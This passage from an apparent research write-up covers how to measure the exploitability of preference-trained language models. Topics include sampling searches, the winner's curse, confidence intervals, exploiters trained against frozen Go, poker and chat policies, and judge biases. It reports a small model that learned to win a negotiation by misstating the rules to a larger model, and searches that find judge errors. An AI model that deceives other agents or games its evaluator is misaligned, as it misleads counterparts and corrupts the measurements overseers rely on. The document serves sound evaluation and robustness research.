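Some training methods already do most of this. SPPO, introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), draws K responses from the current policy and estimates each one's win rate by comparing them with each other, which takes about K² judge calls. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), uses K = 5. These estimates may be good enough for training, but they would be misleading as measurements. Suppose the judge ranks the five responses consistently and with certainty. The best response beats the other four, so its estimated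 win rate is 100%. But it would beat a new response from the same policy only five times in six, because the new response has a one in six chance of being the best of the six.

### Why the winner needs a second test

Suppose all 64 candidates have a true win rate of 50% against π, and each gets 20 yes-or-no comparisons. Some will win more than ten by luck. If the results are independent, the best of the 64 wins 15.1 comparisons on average, or about 76%. An evaluator who stopped at step 4 would report an exploitability of 0.26, although none of the candidates beats π more than half the time.

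Adding prompts only narrows the error bar around the wrong number, because every prompt adds the same false margin. Adding comparisons per candidate reduces the false margin, but slowly, since it shrinks with the square root of their number. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 3,400 comparisons per candidate. Scoring the chosen candidate again on fresh comparisons removes the false margin, because the luck in the first score does not carry over and the new score averages 50%.

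Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that it inflates the top model's score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points across 14 language-model benchmarks. Their estimate is 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, which had ranked 173 models on 500 software tasks. The inflation is far worse in a best-response search because the search picks a winner separately for each prompt, using a few dozen comparisons per candidate instead of hundreds of tasks.

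Usually the candidates do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula for how large a part. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true win rates and e the standard deviation of the error in each estimate. If both are roughly normal and the errors are independent:

apparent lead of the winner over the average candidate = κ × √(s² + e²)

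real share of that lead = s² / (s² + e²)

Here κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 2.34 for N = 64. If the candidates' true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each candidate gets 32 yes-or-no comparisons, then e is about 8.8 points. The chosen candidate appears to win 81% of the time but really wins 68%. The best of the 64 candidates wins about 73%, so the search usually picks a slightly worse one.

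Hu and Tang found errors of this size in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test set. Final scores on that set exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

Scoring on fresh samples is also biased, but downward. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) proves that the highest of several unbiased estimates overstates the best candidate's true value on average, unless the best candidate always has the highest estimate. Choosing on one set of samples and scoring on another understates that value on average whenever a worse candidate could be chosen. If all candidates are equal, the split-sample score is unbiased, and this is also the case where the naive score does worst. van Hasselt also shows that the downward bias is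 sometimes larger than the upward one, so splitting is not always more accurate, but a downward bias is preferable for a lower bound on exploitability.

Some methods correct for luck without holding samples back. Xu and colleagues redraw the benchmark's tasks many times, repeat the ranking each time, and subtract the average overstatement. In their tests, this cuts the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Their proof assumes a fixed number of models and a growing number of tasks, whereas here there would be 64 candidates and only 32 comparisons for each. *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses cross-fitting, which chooses on one half of the data, scores on the other, then swaps the halves and averages. Both techniques suit cases where no more data can be collected, but here an evaluator can sample π again, and only the chosen candidate needs new comparisons.

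The same error can occur when choosing a method for generating candidates. If an evaluator tries ten methods and reports the highest final score, that score is not independent of the selection. As with a pool of opponents, the remedy is to hold out some prompts for the final measurement.

### What the judge calls buy

With 500 prompts, 64 candidates, 32 responses from π and each pair judged in both orders, step 3 takes 500 × 64 × 32 × 2 = 2,048,000 judge calls. Step 5 adds 500 × 32 × 2 = 32,000, for a total of 2.08 million. Generating the text is much less work, since it takes only 64,000 responses, including the fresh ones.

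The formula above shows whether it is better to use the calls for more candidates or more comparisons. The table gives the chosen candidate's true win rate, again assuming that the candidates' win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Candidates | 8 comparisons each | 32 comparisons each | 128 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59% | 63% | 66% |
| 64 | 62% | 68% | 71% |
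| 256 | 64% | 71% | 76% |

Three of these designs use 2,048 comparisons per prompt. Testing 64 candidates 32 times each finds a candidate that wins 68% of the time, compared with 66% for 16 candidates tested 128 times each and 64% for 256 candidates tested 8 times each. If the candidates' win rates were closer together, the best balance would shift towards testing fewer candidates more times each.

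An evaluator could save comparisons by dropping weak candidates early. For example, it could compare all 64 candidates with four responses, keep the best 16, compare those with eight more, keep the best four, and compare those with the remaining 20. This takes 464 comparisons per prompt instead of 2,048, and the last four candidates are still compared with all 32 responses. The shortcut may drop a good candidate, which would lower the bound but not invalidate it. The bound is valid under any selection rule as long as the final score comes from fresh samples.

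The judge should pick the winner by comparing candidates, though grading each one on its own takes fewer calls (64 per prompt) and may serve to discard the obviously bad ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its grades correlated moderately with the reference labels (0.47), but choosing by grade achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt, and the grades tied in 67% of pairs. With two responses per prompt, direct comparison raised this share from 21% to 61%.

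Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, but ignoring order would be worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swaps the two answers in 1,120 pairs and counts how often the verdict fails to reverse. The rate is 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 44% for a small Qwen 3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Some judges strongly favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) finds that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary 87% of the time among pairs where order affected its verdict. With such a judge, an evaluator who always put the candidate second would find almost any policy exploitable. Instead of judging every pair twice, the evaluator can put each candidate first against half of π's responses and second against the other half. This cancels the same average bias with half the calls, but the result is noisier.

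### Where to get the candidates

The search can only find responses that its source produces. The most convenient source is π itself. Its responses win half the time against π on average, so the best of them usually wins more than half, and the result shows how much π loses by not always giving its better answers. But the search will miss the weakness of a policy that never gives the response it is vulnerable to. In the three-response game, every candidate drawn from "always b" is b, so the search returns zero even though the policy's exploitability is 0.4. Sampling even one c from another source would reveal that the policy can be exploited.

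Drawing more samples from the same source allows the best one to move further from the source distribution, but the gain is slow. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the source is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 64, that is 3.2 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates per prompt, and ordinary long answers can be 200 nats away.

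Suppose the judge strongly prefers a format that the source uses in 1% of its responses. A set of 64 candidates has a 47% chance of including at least one response in that format, or 6% if the source uses it in only 0.1% of responses. The theorem of Hosseini and colleagues for Best-of-Nash similarly requires the number of samples to be at least 4 log(2/ε) times the universal coverage, where ε measures the preference model's error. With ε = 0.1, 64 samples meet this requirement only if no competitor has a coverage above about 5. A competitor that always used the 1% format would have a coverage of at least 100.

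The reference policy is a useful second source of candidates because training may have removed kinds of response that still win. However, Nan and colleagues note that when the reference policy gives a good response a very small probability, a training method that samples only from the current policy can take exponentially many rounds to find it. An evaluator who draws candidates from the reference and current policies faces the same problem.

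Other models and changed instructions can produce responses that π never does, just as they can widen a pool of opponents. A few samples from each of several such sources may include a stronger response than many samples of one model's usual answer. By recording which source produced the chosen candidates, the developer can also see what π is losing to.

Rewriting means asking a model to improve a draft. Most models do this poorly without special training. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) tests small models on rewriting their own answers. A preference model favours the new version over the old one 55% of the time for the untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 49% after training with Nash-MD. A model trained to rewrite reaches 61%. A low average success rate matters less in a search, which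 needs only one good rewrite out of many.

Search by training, in which a model learns to beat π, can move much further from its starting point than any of these sources.

### Confidence intervals

Because the 32 final comparisons on a prompt are not independent, the simplest correct method is to average them into one score per prompt and calculate the standard error from the 500 scores:

standard error² = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / M) / number of prompts

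In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives this formula for repeated answers to the same question. Suppose the chosen candidates win 60% of the time on average, with true win rates that vary between prompts by a standard deviation of 20 points. With 32 yes-or-no comparisons per prompt, the standard error is about 1.0 point. Treating all 16,000 comparisons as independent would give 0.4 points. Miller finds a larger discrepancy on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping of questions by passage triples the standard error.

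In this example, a one-sided 95% interval gives a win rate of at least 58.4%, so the evaluator can report an exploitability of at least 0.084 for that judge and prompt population.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise from sampling answers from the noise due to which prompts were drawn. More samples per prompt reduce only the first, and here the second is larger. Cutting the final comparisons from 32 to 8 raises the standard error only from 0.96 to 1.14 points, while doubling the number of prompts instead lowers it to 0.68.

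A bootstrap, which estimates the error by redrawing the data many times, should redraw whole prompts, each with all its comparisons. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for any grouping the user specifies. Prompts that are translations or paraphrases of one another should count as one unit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual normal approximation fails with fewer than a few hundred data points, even with a correction for clusters. Five hundred prompts are probably enough for an overall figure, but not for separate figures on a dozen topics with 40 prompts each.

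### Estimates below zero

A split-sample estimate of exploitability can be negative, even though true exploitability is never below zero. This can happen by chance when the true margin is small. It can also happen when the source of candidates is weak, because even the best of them may lose to π.

Replacing a negative final estimate with zero is harmless, because zero is always a valid lower bound. But replacing negative estimates prompt by prompt biases the average upward. If every chosen candidate truly wins half the time, 32 yes-or-no comparisons per prompt will put about half the prompts slightly above zero and half slightly below. Setting the negative ones to zero gives an average of 0.035 instead of zero, which reintroduces a small winner's curse.

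The safe way to use the zero is to add a copy of π to the candidates. The copy's win rate against π is exactly one half, so there is no need to measure it. When no other candidate scores above one half in step 3, the competitor copies π on that prompt and gets a final score of one half. This choice depends only on the first set of samples, so it doesn't bias the estimate from the second set.

A recent experiment produced a negative estimate. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) measures how exploitable six language models are at asymmetric matching pennies. In this game, two players each choose between two actions, and one gains by matching the other's choice while the other gains by mismatching. It is not a preference game, because there are no texts to compare and no judge. Each model answers each version of the prompt 10 or 40 times in separate conversations. Foster uses half of the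 answers to pick the opponent's better action and the other half to calculate what that action earns.

The table shows the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, starting with the model that loses least when it has a random number tool. The last column gives an upper bound for an opponent who knows the model's exact choice probabilities.

| Model | Gain without the tool | Gain with the tool | 95% interval with the tool | Upper bound with the tool |
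|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | −7.3 to 4.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | −1.9 to 9.3 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 5.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 4.0 to 9.2 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 8.9 to 13.3 | 16.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 10.1 to 17.3 | 18.8 |

A fully informed opponent can always earn at least its equilibrium payoff, so Haiku's true figure with the tool cannot be −1.5. The estimate is negative because five answers per prompt version are often too few to identify the better action. Foster is right to report it unchanged, since removing negative values would bias the average upward.

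The upper bounds are possible because the game is small. A model's strategy on a given prompt is a single probability, which its answers bound from above and below, and the opponent has only two actions. Haiku's play could still lose up to 14.3% to a perfect opponent. A search over texts gives no such upper bound, because a failed search rules out only the candidates it tried.

### Responding to a policy or to a response

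A competitor that sees the very response it must beat can win often even against an unbeatable policy.

Take the exact von Neumann winner of the three-response game, which gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. A competitor who sees each response before replying answers a with b, b with c, and c with a. It wins:

4/11 × 0.9 + 3/11 × 0.9 + 4/11 × 0.8 = 0.86

So it wins 86% of the time against a policy whose exploitability is zero. The two quantities differ in the order of averaging and maximising, with y' drawn from π:

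max over y of [average over y' of P(y beats y')] ≤ average over y' of [max over y of P(y beats y')]

The left side is the best response's win rate. The right side is the win rate when the competitor can choose a different y after seeing each y'. The two are equal when π always gives the same response, as under greedy decoding, because seeing y' then gives the competitor no new information.

The mistake is easy to make. An evaluator might take one response from π, ask a strong model to improve it, and count how often the judge prefers the improvement. Or the evaluator might draw 64 candidates and one response from π, then check whether any candidate beats that response.

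Skipping step 5 is a milder form of the same mistake, because the evaluator then scores the chosen candidate on the same responses from π that were used to choose it. Suppose the judge's preferences are known exactly, so the only randomness is in π's samples. If the evaluator picks the best of a, b and c against a single response from the winner and scores it on that response, the result is 86%. With two responses it is 74%, and with 32 it is still about 55%.

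Pásztor and colleagues deliberately let the competitor see the response. In their game, a Leader gives a response and a Follower sees it before answering. The game is named after Stackelberg games, in which one player commits first, but in the standard version the follower knows only the leader's policy. The leader's best policy in that version is the von Neumann winner, the policy that does best against an opponent who knows it. If the Follower sees the response itself, randomising no longer protects the Leader.

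The two games therefore reward different policies. In the three-response game, a Leader who always gives c wins 20% of the time against the best Follower, which is the most any Leader can get. The von Neumann winner gets only 14%. But if the opponent must choose without seeing the policy's response, the von Neumann winner can't be beaten, while "always c" can lose 80% of the time. An evaluator who lets the competitor see the response first would therefore wrongly rank "always c" above the von Neumann winner.

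Pásztor and colleagues report both kinds of comparison for a Qwen2.5-0.5B model trained with Nash-MD. When their Follower rewrites that model's answer, the rewrite beats the original 60.0% of the time. When the Follower instead rewrites a draft by its own Leader, the rewrite beats a separate answer from the Nash-MD model 59.4% of the time. Only the second figure gives a lower bound on exploitability (0.094, before accounting for sampling error), because the Leader and Follower together then act as an ordinary policy that receives only the prompt.

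The two figures are close, which suggests that this Follower makes general improvements and doesn't tailor its reply to the weaknesses of the answer it is given. The starting drafts differ, though, so the comparison isn't a clean test. A cleaner test would give the Follower a draft from the Nash-MD model and score the rewrite twice, once against that draft and once against new answers from that model. Only the score against new answers would count towards exploitability.

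## Training an exploiter

An exploiter is a model trained only to beat one frozen policy π. Its win rate against π on new prompts gives another lower bound on π's exploitability. A sampling search can only find responses that some existing model already gives fairly often. Training can find rarer ones, because each success makes similar responses more likely on the next attempt.

### Freezing one side of the game

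Once π is frozen, each response y to a prompt x has a fixed value, P(y beats π | x). In self-play both players change, so a response that is good at one step may be bad later. Timbers and colleagues' method for large games relies on fixing one player, which turns a two-player game into a single-player problem that standard reinforcement learning can handle.

In each training step for text, the exploiter generates several responses to a prompt, π generates a few, and the judge compares the exploiter's responses with π's. The reward for each exploiter response is its average verdict, and the update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. The exploiter sees the prompt but not π's responses, so the result is an ordinary policy.

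Developers already train models in almost this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reward came mainly from a judge's comparisons of its responses with an "anchor" response. Replacing the anchor with fresh samples from π would turn this into exploiter training. The developers kept the response and the anchor in the same order for each prompt, so the judge's position bias affected all responses to that prompt equally and cancelled out. They also found that plain verdicts worked better than the judge's raw preference scores, which gave nearly the maximum reward for trivial differences. Their reward included a length penalty, which an exploiter should not have unless the evaluator also wants to exclude long competitors.

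The evaluator needs three separate sets of prompts, the first of which is for training the exploiter. The evaluator uses the second to choose among checkpoints, random starts and decoding settings, and the third to compute the final score. The final score uses new responses from π, and each pair of responses is judged in both orders. The exploiter's decoding settings matter because a best response doesn't need to randomise. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, the best-response agents make some random moves during training but none during evaluation. For text, the evaluator can similarly try the exploiter at a low temperature.

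A run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, generates 76,800 exploiter responses. Comparing each with four samples from π takes about 307,000 judge calls, while the sampling search over 500 prompts takes 2.08 million.

### How loose the lower bound can be

The exploiter's true win rate against π can't exceed the best response's. How close it comes depends on the training. In two small games, Leduc poker and liar's dice, Timbers and colleagues could compute exactly how much a best response would win, and their neural-network exploiters won 86% to 97% as much. In a much larger poker game, their exploiter managed only 69% against a program that always calls, even though a good counter-strategy is simply to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if the odds are better than even.

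Poker also shows how much the result depends on the search method. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced the local best response, which requires no training. At each turn, it uses the opponent's known strategy to work out which cards the opponent probably holds, then picks the action that would be best if nobody bet again. It follows the rules of poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a true best response would win.

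Programs can nearly tie with each other and still lose heavily to an exploiter. The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of each other (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling tested two of them and two older programs against the local best response, which won at least 3,180 thousandths per hand from each. That is more than four times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

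The table shows some of these winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, under three settings of the search. The last column is for a program that keeps full information about the cards but considers only a few bet sizes.

| Actions open to the search | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,040 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
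| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 619 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The full-card program appears unbeatable with few bet sizes but loses heavily with more. Hyperborean looks the hardest of the four to exploit in the second row and the easiest in the third. The search does worse there when it can bet in every round, because it bets too much too early.

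An evaluator comparing several policies should therefore use the same exploiter recipe for all of them. Otherwise, the policy whose exploiter gets the most effort would tend to look the worst. A shared recipe can still rank policies wrongly, as the second row shows, so it is safer to run several recipes against each policy and keep its highest result.

The same looseness has appeared with language models. Munos and colleagues compared thirteen trained summarisation models, only one of which was built as a best response to the starting model. That model gave the weakest lower bound of the thirteen on the starting model's exploitability.

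### Trained opponents in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the best-known exploiters against frozen copies of KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. Training the first exploiter took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the exploiter was ahead, which ended the game.

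When the researchers patched KataGo to prevent such passes, the exploiter lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new exploiter against the patched version, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new exploiter won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo, even when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Both exploiters lose to human amateurs, so an exploiter doesn't have to be good at the game in general.

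KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the exploiter's win rate fell to almost zero. After further training against the new versions, the exploiter won 47% of games against one of them, which was using enough search to play at a superhuman level. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried a stronger defence, alternating between training a defender and training an exploiter for nine rounds. A new exploiter, trained with less than 5% of the final defender's compute, still beat it 81% of the time when the defender used a moderate amount of search.

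A policy that beats an old exploiter may be as easy for a new one to beat. Exploiters also transfer poorly to other policies. The ring exploiter won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs. Each frozen policy therefore needs an exploiter trained against it.

### Where the exploiter starts

Wang and colleagues started from a randomly initialized network, partly to encourage exploration, and trained it against weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones. A randomly initialized language model would produce gibberish and lose every comparison, so all its responses would get the same reward and it would learn nothing.

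A copy of π is the most convenient starting point for a text exploiter. It initially wins exactly half its games against π, so any progress is easy to see, but it shares π's blind spots. The reference policy and other developers' models are useful alternatives, and an exploiter can find different weaknesses depending on where it starts. Tseng and colleagues found a new type of exploit, unrelated to rings, by starting from an early checkpoint of an old exploiter. The resulting exploiter won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo.

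If the model an exploiter starts from never produces a winning response, training can't reinforce one. Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiter learned to beat a program that had trained for 50,000 batches, but not the same program after 100,000. They think the exploiter never won a game against the later version and so had nothing to learn from. Repeated runs gave similar results, so new random seeds would not have solved the problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a similar failure with a language model. The judge would have rewarded a particular kind of answer, but the model gave it only five times in a run of 76,800 responses and never learned to produce it. One remedy is to fine-tune the exploiter first on the best responses from a sampling search.

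### The penalty for leaving the start

Exploiters are usually trained with a penalty for moving away from their starting point. This penalty pushes them toward the best response in the regularised game, so they can miss a large weakness in the model being tested.

Suppose π always gives b in the three-response game, and the exploiter starts as a near copy of π that gives c with a tiny probability. Response c beats π 90% of the time and b beats it 50% of the time. With a penalty weight β, perfect training multiplies the odds of c over b by:

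exp((0.9 − 0.5) / β)

For β = 0.01, this is e⁴⁰. If c starts 40 nats below b, the trained exploiter gives b and c equally often. If c starts 60 nats below b, which is still a much smaller gap than for many ordinary long answers, the exploiter gives c about twice in a billion responses. Its measured margin is then essentially zero, although π loses to c nine times in ten.

Without the penalty, the exploiter can drift into strange text and may win by fooling the judge. It makes sense to train one exploiter with the penalty and one without, and to score both by win rate alone. Reporting how far each moved from its starting point, in nats, also helps readers see what kind of competitor beat π.

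### Why to report a curve

A single win rate depends on when training stopped. In the same game, suppose the exploiter starts with a one-in-a-million probability of c and trains without a penalty. Each exact mirror-descent step with a step size of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of c by e^0.04. The exploiter's margin over π is 0.001 after 200 steps, 0.06 after 300 and 0.36 after 400, and it approaches 0.40 with further training. An evaluator who stopped at 200 steps would see a flat line and might conclude that π is nearly unbeatable. With sampled responses, the flat stretch would probably last longer, because the exploiter would rarely produce c.

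The evaluator should plot the exploiter's win rate against its training compute, ideally as a share of the compute used to train π. If the curve is still rising at the end, more training would probably raise the bound. If it is flat, the exploiter may have reached the best response, or it may be stuck on a weaker policy.

The curve also shows how hard a weakness is to find, which exploitability does not measure. Timbers and colleagues propose measuring a policy's strength by how much training an exploiter needs to beat it. Their Go exploiter eventually beat its target at every search setting they tried, but took much longer when the target searched more before each move. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new exploiter for 10,000 updates against each checkpoint in the larger games. Using the same number of updates each time makes checkpoints comparable, but gives only one point on each curve.

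Several random starts are necessary because training can get stuck. Tseng and colleagues trained nine defenders, three of which seemed fairly robust against the exploiters built for them. The last exploiter in the series beat all three, so the researchers concluded that training had got stuck for the earlier exploiters. The evaluator should report the result from the best start, chosen on the second set of prompts, because the average over starts would understate the strength of the best exploiter found. The report should also include the spread across starts.

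### One exploiter for many prompts

The best response can choose a different text for every prompt, but an exploiter has to learn a general rule that works on prompts it has not seen. Suppose π always gives a on half the prompts and b on the other half, and the exploiter can't tell which half a prompt belongs to. Its best policy is to give b every time, which wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. A separate search on each prompt would find b for the first half and c for the second, and win 90% of the time. The exploiter's margin over 50% is therefore 0.2, although π's exploitability is 0.4.

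A sampling search has the opposite weakness. It starts afresh on every prompt, whereas an exploiter that succeeds with an unusual format on one prompt during training becomes more likely to use it on others. The evaluator can also combine the two methods by drawing the search's candidates from the trained exploiter. The exploiter then supplies kinds of response that π never gives, and the search adapts them to the prompt.

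### What carries over from games to text

The single-player problem and the lower bound carry over exactly to language models, as do the practical warnings about stalled training and old exploiters, but the size of the Go results does not.

The Go exploiters win by leading KataGo, over many moves, into positions that it misjudges, and they see each reply before choosing the next move. In the preference game, the prompt is fixed and both players answer once without seeing the other's response, so the exploiter can't influence what π writes. It can only find responses that the judge prefers to π's. A 97% win rate in Go is therefore no reason to expect a similar rate for text.

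A win also means something different in a preference game than in chess or Go, where one hidden line of play can beat a strong program every time. A judge's preferences between texts are often less decisive, and the most successful competitor may win only 60% of the time, so the size of the margin is more informative.

Wang and colleagues wanted to show that their Go exploiters had found specific weaknesses and were not just better players, so they looked for a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter. An evaluator can run the same test on a text exploiter by playing it against the other models in a pool. If the exploiter beats them all, π probably just gives worse answers than it could. If it loses to models that π beats, the preferences form a cycle, and training π to beat this exploiter may create a new weakness. Both cases count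 equally towards exploitability.

### An exploiter in a negotiation game

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment with a frozen chat model. Two language models repeatedly divide a set of coins. In each round, each model privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The model with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The models each send one message, then propose how many coins to take. If their requests add up to more than the number of coins, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

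The researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and trained the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B to maximise its own reward against it. On average over three random starts, the small model did poorly at first, began to exploit the large one after about 50 training steps, and then widened its lead. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. Holding scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

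Advantage Alignment is a training method that rewards agents for cooperating with cooperative partners and retaliating against greedy ones. In eight runs, new models trained against agents that had been trained this way and then frozen could not exploit them and learned to cooperate instead.

The first result shows that a small model can learn to beat a particular large one within a modest training run. The second is much less relevant to the preference game, because it comes from a game where both players can gain at once, and a model trained to maximise its own reward will cooperate there if that earns more. Advantage Alignment agents earn about 42 per round with copies of themselves. Greedy agents earn less than that against them, but still outscore them by 30.0 to 26.2. In a preference game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so that lead is what would count. Piche and colleagues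 also note that their robustness tests are empirical and don't guarantee worst-case performance.

### No such test found for preference-trained models

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which anyone trained an exploiter against a frozen, preference-optimised language model under a general preference function. One may exist, but such experiments are not standard practice.

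Several papers come close to training an exploiter against a finished model. Munos and colleagues trained a competitor against a frozen target, using a general preference model, but the target was the starting model, before any preference training. Nan and colleagues use adversarial policies to explore during training, not to test the finished model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains language models to search for errors in the preference model, so the target is the judge. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements a method that aims at the von Neumann winner, but scores the resulting models by their win rates against GPT-4o and an older GPT-4.

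The Leader and Follower of Pásztor and colleagues give the strongest hint of what an exploiter might find. Together they beat a Nash-MD model 59.4% of the time, while the Leader alone wins 50.3%. The researchers did not train the Follower against the Nash-MD model, and they chose its settings by its win rate against the starting model. Both models have half a billion parameters and trained for 1,000 steps with 32 prompts each, so training an exploiter against the Nash-MD model at the same scale would take little compute.

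## When the judge is wrong

Sampling searches and exploiters both measure how easily a competitor can beat π under one judge. If that judge is a model used in place of people, the result can make π look weaker or stronger than it would under human judges. A search may find answers that only the model prefers, and a policy trained on the model's preferences may look unbeatable even though people would prefer other answers.

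### Exploitability under the judge and under people

Suppose the three-response game describes people's preferences, and we add a fourth response, d. People prefer each of the other responses to d 90% of the time. The judge agrees with people about a, b and c, but prefers d to each of them 70% of the time.

| Policy | Exploitability under the judge | Exploitability under people |
|---|---|---|
| (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) over a, b and c | 0.20 | 0 |
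| Always d | 0 | 0.40 |

A search against the first policy finds d and gives an exploitability of 0.20, although people don't prefer any response to this policy's more than half the time. Training against the judge leads to the second policy. No search under the same judge can find a weakness in that policy, but people prefer any of the other three responses to the one it gives.

The exploitability of π measured with the judge can't differ from its true exploitability by more than the judge's largest error in any response's win rate against π. That error may be far larger than the judge's average error, and a search for the best response to π tends to find it.

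### Why a search finds the judge's errors

A search keeps the candidate with the highest judged win rate. A candidate can come first because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so the judge usually overrates the winner. The winner's curse formula applies, with the judge's error in place of sampling error. Suppose the true win rates of 64 candidates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The chosen candidate then has an average win rate of 76% according to the judge and 71% according to people. Fresh samples from π don't correct this, because the judge makes the same error again.

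Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose the judge is right about 999 responses in 1,000 and overrates the other by 40 points. Its average error is 0.04 points, too small for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. A set of 64 random candidates includes an overrated response on 6% of prompts, but an exploiter could learn to produce one on almost every prompt.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can reveal little about how it will behave as a training target. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard in place of people and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that didn't had fairly similar agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test set, but they behaved very differently when used to train policies. Policies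 trained with the non-reasoning judges kept scoring higher with those judges while their scores under the gold standard began to fall.

General preference models may be more prone to such errors than reward models. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* gives a simple case in which preferences follow a score. A reward model can pool all the labels that involve a response, while an unrestricted preference model estimates each pair separately. With 100 responses and 100 labels per pair, the paper's formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.04 of the truth for the reward model, but only within 0.25 for the preference model. These are upper bounds on the error, and real preference models share what they learn across pairs, so the practical difference is probably smaller.

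### Order effects

Judging both orders removes the advantage of appearing in the judge's favoured position, but it introduces a smaller error in the other direction. If a judge picks the second answer on 30% of pairs regardless of content, and prefers the candidate on 70% of the rest, the candidate wins 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 64% of the time, averaged over both orders. The measured exploitability is then 0.14 instead of 0.20. This is still a valid lower bound, but it makes π look harder to beat than it is, and the error grows as the judge becomes more sensitive to order.

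Yu and colleagues record a tie when the judge's verdicts in the two presentation orders disagree. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same as averaging the two, since a tie counts as half a win. Letting the judge declare ties itself works less well, and in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* it increased position bias and the number of inconsistent preferences.

How often the order of the answers affects the verdict depends on the judge and the task. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot answers containing advertising, finds that swapping the answers changes the verdict 31% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24% of the time for the best judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports rates of 56% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset and 79% for GPT-4o-mini on another. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* finds 908 pairs where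 order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict and 142 where it affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the rate on the test's own prompts and responses and report it beside the exploitability.

### Length and style

Judges often favour longer answers, and a search will exploit that. The usual correction, described in *SP^2DPO* (2026), fits a logistic regression to separate the effect of length from that of quality, then calculates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

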